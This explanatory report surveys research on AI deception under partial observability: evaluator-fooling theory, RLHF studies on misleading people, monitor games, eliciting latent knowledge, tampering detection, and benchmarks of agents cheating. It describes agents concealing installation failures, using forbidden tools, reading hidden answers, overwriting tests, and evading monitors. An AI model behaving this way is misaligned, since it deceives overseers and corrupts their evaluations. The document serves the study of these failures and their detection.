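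### Why at least one of the two must occur

Since $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the two sides of the same difference, every policy satisfies

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Theorem 4.5 in the paper follows from this. It assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

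The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the best-looking policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best one. If it has more overestimation, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since it also looks better. If it has less underestimation, it meets the definition of overjustification, since it is also worse. The condition that the truly best policy doesn't also look best rules out ties, in which a worse policy could look exactly as good without looking better.

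The theorem sorts failures into two kinds but doesn't show how often they happen or how much true value they lose. It assumes that the best-looking policy differs from the truly best one, and the result follows by arithmetic. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate it quantitatively, showing that the evaluation error in favour of the best-looking policy must exceed the error in favour of the truly best policy by at least the true value lost. In the installation example with $h = 0.25$, the difference in error is 2.25 and the loss is 1.

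An evaluation error also does not prove that training chose badly. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the agent learns the best available action even though the evaluator overrates it. In another of their cases, the agent learns an action that is better than it looks but still not the best. The best action looks identical to a terrible one, so the evaluator gives both a low rating and the agent does not learn the best one. Checking whether the agent's work is as good as it seems would not reveal that it missed a better action.

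### Can the developer correct for what the evaluator misses?

A developer who knew what evaluators can see, and what they believe when they see it, could try to allow for it. If a silent log looks worth 2.5 and the evaluator has $h = 0.25$, the developer knows that 2.5 is an average of a concealed failure's worth and an untouched machine's worth. This doesn't settle what either is worth separately. Theorem 5.2 describes exactly what remains unknown, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. A return function $\tilde{G}$ fits all the feedback if and only if

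$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

Here $c$ is a constant. $G' \in \ker \mathbf{B}$ means that, for every log the evaluator could see, the change $G'$ averages to zero under their beliefs. $G' \in \operatorname{im} \Gamma$ means that some assignment of rewards to individual states produces the change. Lang and colleagues call the set of changes that meet both conditions the *ambiguity*. If this set contains only zero, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant.

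In the first installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely. Both are worth 10, but the evaluator would make exactly the same choices if success were worth 110 with error messages discarded and −90 with them kept, because the average would still be 10. If a developer's algorithm arrived at those values, it would train the agent to discard error messages every time.

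The second example has no such ambiguity, because the total return is a sum of rewards for individual states and the developer can learn from other logs what skipping the installation is worth. Suppose skipping is worth zero, and an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a quiet success and so values the log at 0.5. The developer can then infer that a quiet success is worth 5.

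Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs, using four settings of their two examples.

| Chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing a silent log | Ordinary training | Training that models the partial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% concealed failure | Conceals failures | Conceals failures |
| 10% | 90% concealed failure | Tries openly when it shouldn't try | Doesn't try (best) |
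| 50% | 90% quiet success | Doesn't try when it should | Installs quietly (best) |
| 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with unwanted messages | Installs quietly (best) |

Ordinary training failed in all four settings, and modelling the partial view fixed all but the first. The first two settings had ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the success in the second to luck. Their theory explains only the successes in the last two, which had no ambiguity.

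Modelling the evaluator can also make things worse. In one example from Lang and colleagues, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than maximising how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator. When the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return function, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. But the developer still needs a good estimate of those beliefs, which differ between people. Nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer, so they suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the few features that affect the reward.

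The underlying problem disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows the agent's exact policy. Suppose the agent leaves the machine untouched half the time and otherwise tries to install the software, with a 50 per cent chance of success, and conceals any failure. A third of the silent logs then come from concealed failures, so the evaluator values a silent log at 2. A quarter of all logs show a success, so the evaluator values the policy at $\tfrac{1}{4}(10) + \tfrac{3}{4}(2) = 4$, which is its true worth. The evaluator still overrates the concealed failures and underrates the untouched machines, but these errors cancel out. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and an evaluator who knew that much could judge the policy without looking at any logs. Still, the case suggests that the evaluator's beliefs do less harm the more accurately they reflect changes in the agent.

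The installation examples have only a few states. The model also assumes that the log depends only on what happened to the computer, so it doesn't cover agents that tell the evaluator how the work went, as most AI assistants do. Whether training can ensure honest reports at all is a separate question, with its own impossibility results.

### Experiments with human evaluators

A simulated evaluator can't show how people respond to a trained model. AI systems had already exploited many automatic graders, but a person might notice tricks that a program would miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do, using two 7-billion-parameter language models, which are small and old by current standards.

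In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers knew the correct answers to the reading questions from untimed readers, and knew whether each program was correct from larger sets of tests, averaging 34 per program.

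The researchers trained the models with automated rewards instead of the evaluators' own judgements. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. Its correlation with an evaluator's judgement was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two evaluators.

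| Task and training signal | Rise in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | All judgements wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

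Correctness barely improved. Wrong approvals rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as per cent. In relative terms, evaluators became about 60 per cent more likely to approve a wrong output. The comparison includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't depend on how many mistakes each version made.

If an approval counts as a point, this is deceptive inflation compared with the untrained model, since both the ratings and the overestimation rose. The evaluators had access to everything they needed, but not enough time to study it. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase in overestimation wasn't due to a lack of effort.

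Wen and colleagues also found that both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing and its arguments contained fewer contradictions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, which led evaluators to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

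To check whether the reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness. Correctness then improved, and wrong approvals rose much less.

A later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, gives reason to doubt these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and experiments, and report that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and that these bugs may account for much of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

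The figures from Wen and colleagues therefore no longer show that standard RLHF misleads people this much. The check with models trained on correctness doesn't solve this problem, because training that works with one reward can still go wrong with another. Even without bugs, the programming reward was unusually easy to game. It required passing only two easy tests, which may fairly reflect what the students checked, but a developer with a larger set of tests would have little reason to use only two.

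*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, 2025) used a human study set in a marketplace to compare models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback that took later outcomes into account. Users of the model trained on immediate feedback became significantly less satisfied once they learned how things had turned out. This result is directly relevant to partial observability, because the ratings changed when users received the missing information. However, the study covered only one kind of task, and satisfaction may also fall because of bad luck that no adviser could have foreseen.

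*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that ratings and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses received the evaluators' top rating, and on a marketplace benchmark the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

All these comparisons assume that people's ratings reflect settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that ratings often don't, because people asked about values may make up an answer on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The evaluator in the theory always knows what each outcome is worth, so showing a real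 evaluator more of the work might remove less error than the theory implies.

### Setting a monitor on the agent

Li and colleagues propose adding a second AI system that sees what the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator still rewards the agent for the visible result. A *monitor* then reads the full record of the agent's work and either accuses the agent of deception, citing evidence, or reports that it found none. A third model, the *verifier*, checks the accusation and gives it a score $V$. The monitor receives $V$, and the agent receives

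$$R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V$$

where $R_{\text{obs}}$ is the reward for the visible result and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the installation example with $h = 0.25$, a penalty of more than 2.5 for each exposed failure would make reporting the better choice.

The researchers treat this as a game and look for an equilibrium in which the monitor always makes the highest-scoring report and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. They prove that if the verifier is perfect, every equilibrium is honest, meaning that the agent doesn't deceive and the monitor would catch it if it did. The proof assumes that at least one of the truly best policies is honest, and that the expected penalty for any deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from the evaluator's errors.

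The result also holds for an imperfect verifier, within limits. A perfect verifier would give $c$ for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly finding nothing and $-c$ for any other report, so the best report would score at least $c more than any other. If every average score is off by less than $c/2$, the best report still scores highest, though the penalties must still be large enough to deter the agent.

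They tested the method on small language models in three settings. In a question-answering task, the agent could search for information or use a forbidden tool that gave it the correct answers. In a shopping task, it could use two restricted tools that made purchases easier. In a role-playing task, a user questioned the agent, which played a professional with a hidden motive or mistake. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three agents. In all but the first two rows, training started from an agent that had already learned to maximise the visible reward.

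| Training | Answered without forbidden tool | Used forbidden tool | Bought without restricted tools | Deceived user in role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 33.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 69.0% |
| Visible reward only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 30.9% |
| With an untrained monitor | 37.6% | 24.8% | 80.5% | 96.6% |
| With a trained monitor | 47.4% | 0% | 85.9% | 7.2% |
| With a weaker trained monitor | 47.8% | 0% | 85.2% | 5.6% |

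The question-answering result is a clear case of training on a partial view. The model almost never used the forbidden tool at first, but used it every time once training rewarded only the answer. Both smaller agents did the same. The researchers planted the shortcut, so the result doesn't show how often agents would find one in ordinary work.

Li and colleagues say that training on visible reward drove deception to nearly 100 per cent in every task, but in their role-play results it rose from 88.3 to 93.4 per cent for one model and fell for the other two. Much of what they count as deception is gaming in this report's terms. In the question-answering task, agents trained only on visible reward used the forbidden tool almost every time but passed off its output as an ordinary search in between 5 and 15 per cent of answers, so they usually broke the rule without disguising it.

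Training the monitor along with the agent seems to have made a real difference, especially in role play. If the monitor is fixed, an agent that happens to use wording the monitor misses is rewarded for it, and training makes that wording more common. A monitor that keeps learning can learn to detect it. The weaker monitor, a model of 3 billion parameters, did about as well as the larger one, though it usually needed more training. The role-play figures varied widely. Another AI model judged whether the agents had deceived the user, and it agreed with people in 93.3 per cent of 480 checked cases.

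The theoretical guarantee is harder to apply because it requires the verifier's error to stay within a limit of $0.5c$ on every possible input, whereas the researchers estimated the error from average rates of wrongly rejected and wrongly approved reports. With the complete design, the largest estimate among the three models they tried as verifiers was $0.485c$, just inside the limit. The estimate rose above $c$ when they removed either the check that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record or the verifier's step-by-step reasoning. Even a verifier whose average error is within the limit could be wrong every time about one kind of concealment, and training would then reward that kind.

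## What can an evaluator not learn from behaviour alone?

If a log doesn't show whether an installation failed, the evaluator could ask the agent. The answer helps only if the agent reports what it believes, and the evaluator has to train it to do so without being able to observe any more than before. Facts that matter but that the evaluator doesn't observe are called *latent variables*. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train an AI system to report such facts honestly when the system knows them and the people training it don't.

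### The guarded vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, which an AI system operates. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a planned sequence of actions. People judge the predicted pictures, and the system carries out plans whose pictures look good. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might stop a burglar, while another lets the burglar swap the diamond for a glass copy, and both lead to the same picture. But a predictor that reliably gets the picture right in the second case has probably taken the swap into account somewhere in its calculations.

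Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. Suppose they write 100 such questions. In 70, the diamond is still on its pedestal, and in the other 30, a thief has carried it off in full view of the camera.

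Two different reporters would get all 100 right. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the camera would believe and answers with that. Their answers differ only where that person would be wrong. If a plan replaces the diamond with a perfect glass copy, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Anyone who relied on the human simulator to choose plans would again choose plans that fool the camera.

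The table shows how the two reporters' marks change with small changes to the 100 questions.

| What the evaluator gets right | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 100 | 100 |
| All but 3, where a glass copy fools them | 97 | 100 |
| All but 3, where they slip at random | 97 | 97 |
| All 100, including 3 swaps the camera doesn't show | 100 | 97 |

The last row shows a strategy that Christiano and colleagues considered, in which a trusted person operates the vault, hides the diamond in a way that would fool someone watching, and then marks the answers. This penalises a reporter that simulates the watcher. But a reporter could still get 100 by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick the operator might have thought of. It would answer wrongly only on tricks that no person understands, and nobody can write training questions about those.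 Giving the operator AI assistants makes the simulated person cleverer, but the vault's AI system may always have learned something that the assisted person hasn't.

### When the evaluator's mistakes are predictable

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned these observations into theorems. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect facts, decisions and scores. An arrow shows that one thing affects another, and an arrow into a decision shows what information the decision-maker has. In a diagram of the vault, one arrow would run from the diamond to the camera picture, another from the picture to the evaluator's judgement, and a third from the judgement to the score. Another arrow would run from the agent's answer to the score. No arrow would run directly from the diamond to the score, so the diamond could affect the score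 only through what the evaluator believes.

In their terms, an answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is what the agent thinks most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman with a 99 per cent record makes an honest but untruthful call when the linesman is wrong. They call an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess an *evaluation simulator*, a name that allows for evaluators that are not human.

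Theorem 5.1 concerns mistakes like those in the table's second row. A mistake is *learnable* if the agent can recognise a situation in which the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the agent can recognise a glass copy. If copies fool the evaluator 30 per cent of the time, "no" earns the mark in 70 per cent of cases, so the honest answer scores better. If copies fool the evaluator 60 per cent of the time, "yes" scores better, and the mistake is learnable. By the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that always finds the highest-scoring policy is dishonest.

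In the proof, the agent gives the evaluator's answer because matching it earns the highest score. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent this capable has an accurate model of its environment, so when the evaluator is wrong, the agent doesn't believe the answer it gives.

One predictable mistake is enough because, under the definition, an agent is honest only if all its answers are. The proof therefore doesn't show how the agent will answer questions unlike those in training. An agent could copy the evaluator's errors about glass copies and be honest about everything else. The theorem also covers only agents that get the best possible score. In the table, an honest reporter loses 3 marks in 100. How strongly that loss pushes real training towards the simulator depends on how long and how hard developers train.

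Statisticians know how to pay forecasters so that they maximise their expected payment by reporting their real probabilities. Friedl and colleagues explain that this doesn't solve the problem because the payments depend on the true outcome, which the evaluator can't see here. They add that the method works only while the payments continue, but people want honest answers from a finished system that gains nothing by giving them.

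### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

The paper's main impossibility result, Theorem 5.2, covers the table's first row. Suppose the evaluator is right about everything in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method is *indifferent* between agents that score equally well, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The best behaviour is the same for both goals throughout training but differs where the evaluator is wrong. Lang and colleagues' ambiguity theorem is similar in that several accounts of what people value can fit all their feedback.

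The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. It follows immediately from this assumption that the developers may get the simulator. The theorem adds an explanation of why a perfect score can't reduce their uncertainty. The paper's abstract omits the assumption and states that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a method that scores only behaviour need not be indifferent, because learning algorithms favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

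The theorem therefore doesn't prove that training selects the simulator. It would hold whether one training run in a million produced a simulator or all but one did. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious which of the two reporters training would find. Training might also find a different reporter, such as one that is honest about everything except the camera.

A perfect score is not evidence of honesty if the simulator would also have earned one. Better evidence could come from knowing how the learning algorithm chooses between solutions, or from questions that the evaluator would have got wrong but someone knows the answer to.

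### What could favour the honest reporter?

A learning algorithm's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some of the solutions that fit its data over others. Developers can add to this bias by penalising features they don't want. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity, which might favour a direct translator over a human simulator. The translator needs only to find the diamond in the predictor's calculations, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons about the world. As the predictor grows, however, the translator may become the more complex of the two. A predictor that tracked individual atoms would have no single entry for "diamond", and translating from atoms into everyday objects could take more instructions than simulating a person.

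"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents a penalty on computing time as a more promising approach. The penalty could favour a translator, which can reuse the predictor's work on what happened in the vault, over a simulator, which has to reason through the scene again as a person would. But if the training questions are easy for people, simulating a person may take little computation. The paper leaves open whether carefully chosen harder questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

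Developers could also compare answers across similar cases. Suppose a thief leaves a visible tear in a fake screen during one break-in and no trace during another that is nearly identical. A human simulator would report only the theft that a person could detect, and this inconsistency might expose the simulator. But Christiano and colleagues suggest that a more elaborate dishonest reporter could keep its answers consistent.

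They wanted a method that would work however capable AI systems became, so they rejected any proposal for which they could describe one plausible case of failure. Such a case shows that a proposal isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail. A developer might reasonably use a complexity penalty that had worked on every system tested so far. They set the stricter standard because they feared that methods suited to human-level systems might fail soon after systems passed that level, leaving too little time to find new ones. Friedl and colleagues still offered no solution in 2026.

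The impossibility theorem also doesn't cover feedback that uses more than the agent's answers. If developers could read the diamond's location in the predictor's calculations, they could penalise a reporter that contradicted it. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations represent, to provide such feedback. They cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) as one attempt to predict a model's beliefs this way. They warn that an AI system may have no beliefs in a form anyone can interpret. Even if it does, someone has to check that the method identifies them correctly, which is easiest on facts people already know.

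The evaluator can also gain a way to observe the fact directly. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a set of scales under the diamond could let the evaluator detect the glass copy and mark answers about it correctly. Experiments are needed to show how much wider observation helps in practice. Christiano and colleagues favoured using many independent sensors but didn't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fooled them all.

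### Which extra observations help?

A second camera next to the first would add nothing if the glass copy looked like the real diamond to both. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a general account of when another observer helps. It sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members look the same to a given observer, and calls this grouping the observer's *partition*. Any conclusion the observer draws from what it perceives must be the same for every member of a group. The real diamond and the perfect copy are in one group for the camera, so no rule for marking pictures can give them different marks. Scales would split the group if the copy had a different weight.

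An evaluator cannot distinguish between behaviours that look the same to it. This is almost true by definition, but it limits what a test can establish. Mahran gives the example of a judge who checks worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning is either valid or flawed and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer, so the solutions fall into ten pairs that the judge cannot tell apart. The system under test receives a solution and has to return one with the same final answer.

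| What the system reads | Result with this judge |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | Can pass all 20 |
| Answer only | Can pass all 20 |
| Answer only, mistaking 8 for 3 | Must fail at least once |
| Reasoning and answer, mistaking 8 for 3 | Must fail at least once |

A pass in all twenty cases shows that, at minimum, the system can tell the ten answers apart. It sets no upper limit on what the system can distinguish, because a system that also reads the reasoning can give exactly the same replies as one that doesn't. Adding a judge who reads only the reasoning raises the minimum, since the two judges together can distinguish all twenty solutions. Adding another judge who reads only the answers doesn't raise it, and neither does giving the system harder problems while the original judge marks them. Mahran also concludes that behaviour alone can't prove that a system lacks an ability, since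 the system may be hiding it.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that perception is all or nothing, that the same input always gets the same reply, and that the system has no memory of earlier tests. The floor is certain only if the evaluator tries every input, which is impossible for most real tasks. Random replies are easier to deal with, because the evaluator can repeat the test. A system that can't tell 3 from 8 passes on both by luck at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing on both five times in a row is below one in a thousand.

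The treatment of copying is a greater limitation. The model counts a system as distinguishing two inputs if it can act on the difference in any way, including by repeating its input word for word. A language model that can copy its prompt therefore passes the test even if it understands none of the solutions. Mahran accepts this and limits the results to the distinctions a system can draw, which are necessary for competence but don't guarantee it. The floor may therefore be very low for the skills that people want to test, although the point about adding judges still holds.

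### Detecting tampered measurements

Researchers can test how a detector behaves where the evaluator would be wrong, provided they know the truth and withhold it during training. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) did this for *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system makes several measurements look good without achieving the result they should indicate. The paper introduced four datasets, each with a trusted part, where the measurements always matched the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes didn't. The task was to tell real successes from fake ones in the untrusted part without seeing any correct answers from it.

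One set represented the vault as short Python programs, in which code for a "robber" and a "protector" changed a list that initially contained a diamond. Three checks then measured the shine and hardness of the contents and looked for the word "Diamond" in the printed list. In one fake success, the robber replaced the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector had rewritten the other two checks to always pass.

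Another set consisted of stories written by GPT-4 about AI systems with profit targets, and some of these systems planned to fool the auditor. A third used artificial text-editing tasks. The fourth contained programs with test cases. One example is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, so it passes the tests $1+1=2$ and $2+2=4$.

For several of the detection methods, the researchers took a language model trained to predict the measurements and trained a simple classifier on its internal calculations. In one method, they trained the classifier to recognise cases in which the measurements disagreed. If two checks detect the diamond and the third doesn't, something may have interfered with them. The researchers hoped that the classifier would also recognise tampering that every check had missed.

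Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the withheld answers. Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, though the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to this classifier's score. The method based on disagreement did best on the stories and also beat the baselines on text editing, but scored well below the comparison classifier on both. No method made much progress on the programs with test cases, the most realistic set. Roger and colleagues attributed this mainly to the language models' difficulty in judging the programs at all.

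The stories also show that correct training answers can lead to the wrong generalisation. Some classifiers trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 50 per cent on the untrusted ones, meaning they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. Success on the diamond programs shows that this outcome isn't inevitable. Both results are limited evidence about current AI systems, because the language models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters and the researchers wrote the tampering into the examples instead of training a model that learned to tamper. They also used the withheld answers to decide which methods to feature in the main paper, which may make the results look somewhat better than they were.

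The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the output of 19 language models while they were still writing it. In every model, surprisal rose after the change, meaning that the model gave the following text a lower probability. Yet almost none of the models could report what had happened. Models that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question, and larger models were not clearly better at detecting the change.

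A developer who looked at the probabilities would therefore have had a clue missing from the written answers. But an out-of-place word can make the rest of a text harder to predict even for a model that has no representation of who put it there, so the rise in surprisal doesn't show that the models knew about the tampering and didn't report it.

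## What have AI systems done when graded on visible results?

The tampering in the 2023 benchmarks came from the researchers who wrote them. By 2026, AI agents were cheating on ordinary evaluations often enough to make the results unreliable. In June of that year METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results.

### One model, three results

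METR usually measures a model by its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR estimates this by giving the model more than a hundred software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. It counts a run as cheating if the model tries to raise its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, for example, the model obtained hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

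| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The differences look too large for a change in bookkeeping, but they follow from how the estimate works. METR fits a curve of the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

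where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model finishes a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model finishes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks. If it also finishes 40 per cent of eight-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50 per cent at 5 hours. If it finishes 60 per cent of them, the crossing moves to 19 hours, and at 70 per cent it moves to about 210 hours, because the curve is now so flat that it reaches 50 per cent only far beyond the longest task. Relabelling three in ten of the long runs has multiplied the answer by about forty.

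None of the three rules solves the problem. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether honest work would have succeeded, so counting it as a failure may underrate the model, while any cheating that METR missed may lead it to overrate the model. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI gave it. The model's ranking is also uncertain. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both made by Anthropic, but the other two estimates are many times higher.

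OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says that it changed no conclusions because of their review.

This is good evidence that a current model often cheats when a test rewards passing, but it isn't good evidence that training taught it to. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat. Misunderstanding what users want is a weaker explanation, because a year earlier METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had found that the models cheating on its tasks disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

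### Full marks without the work

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored 100 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, by interfering with how the tests reported their results. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of AI agents on hacking exercises, cites this as proof that a benchmark's design, and not just a model's behaviour, makes cheating possible. The result shows that the incentive exists, but it can't be used to estimate how often models act on it, because people built the agent to exploit the benchmark.

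*Every Model Cheats* describes an audit of ordinary runs in which Stein, Brown and colleagues found that agents had searched for published solutions or overwritten tests in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4 per cent) on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Excluding those runs would lower a score of 60 to about 58. Han and colleagues found that agents with a search tool located the correct answers online for about 3 per cent of benchmark questions. *Every Model Cheats* uses a broader definition of cheating that includes failed attempts and probing of the test infrastructure, so its rates would be higher than the audit's even if the agents behaved identically.

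The validity of a score doesn't depend on whether the model meant to cheat. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, argues that an unintended solution is a problem because the evaluation may no longer measure what people think it does. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair by penalising models that follow the intent of the instructions.

Scores can also be too low. If one of the fifty tests for the log-in program specifies the wrong output, a correct program scores 49, and the only way to reach 50 is to game the faulty test by treating it as a special case. Faulty tests also make cheating harder to identify, because an agent that changes one and says so may be trying to repair it.

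### What changes the cheating rate?

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this ambiguity by giving agents tasks that look possible but are difficult, along with an accessible way to cheat. In one task, the agent has to work out a photograph's location from what it shows. The image data contains a clue to a file with the exact coordinates. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does, even if the attempt fails. Most of the other tasks follow the same pattern, with planted material such as another candidate's story or a colleague's protein designs.

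An agent's overall score is the average of its results in the benchmark's ten categories. Nine categories measure how often the agent tried to cheat. The tenth, sycophancy, measures how far the agent's probability estimates move towards the user's opinions or financial interests. The table shows the overall score and four category results for five of the nine agents.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Creative writing | Board games | Software engineering | Overall |
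|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 100% | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 100% | 93% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 78% |

An agent's behaviour in one kind of work is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Claude Opus 5.5 had by far the lowest overall score, but it opened a planted archive of proofs in most of the mathematics tasks.

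Some of this may not be cheating in the ordinary sense, because most of the prompts don't forbid looking at the planted material and a thorough worker might read every file in a folder. Phan and colleagues reply that a candidate must do their own work even if the interviewer hasn't listed every prohibited act. They also found that adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to submit one's own work could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. Unclear expectations therefore seem to explain only part of the cheating.

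In one protein-design run, Claude Opus 5 went looking for a colleague's files after the checker had rejected seven of its designs. According to a summary of its reasoning, it thought that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its own abilities and that it shouldn't look, but its next command opened one of the files.

Phan and colleagues tested the reminders experimentally, changing one thing and keeping the model the same. They made a similar change to another researcher's chess task. The original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which could reasonably suggest that the user wanted a win by any means. When the new prompt asked them to demonstrate their chess ability with other players instead, cheating fell sharply.

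They also changed the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. Most of the companies supply their own. In a general-purpose harness, the average for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 over the nine categories other than sycophancy rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 rose from 48.8 to 60.3, while GPT-6 Astra fell slightly, from 51.7 to 49.2. A cheating rate therefore describes a model with particular instructions and software, and may not carry over to another product built on the same model.

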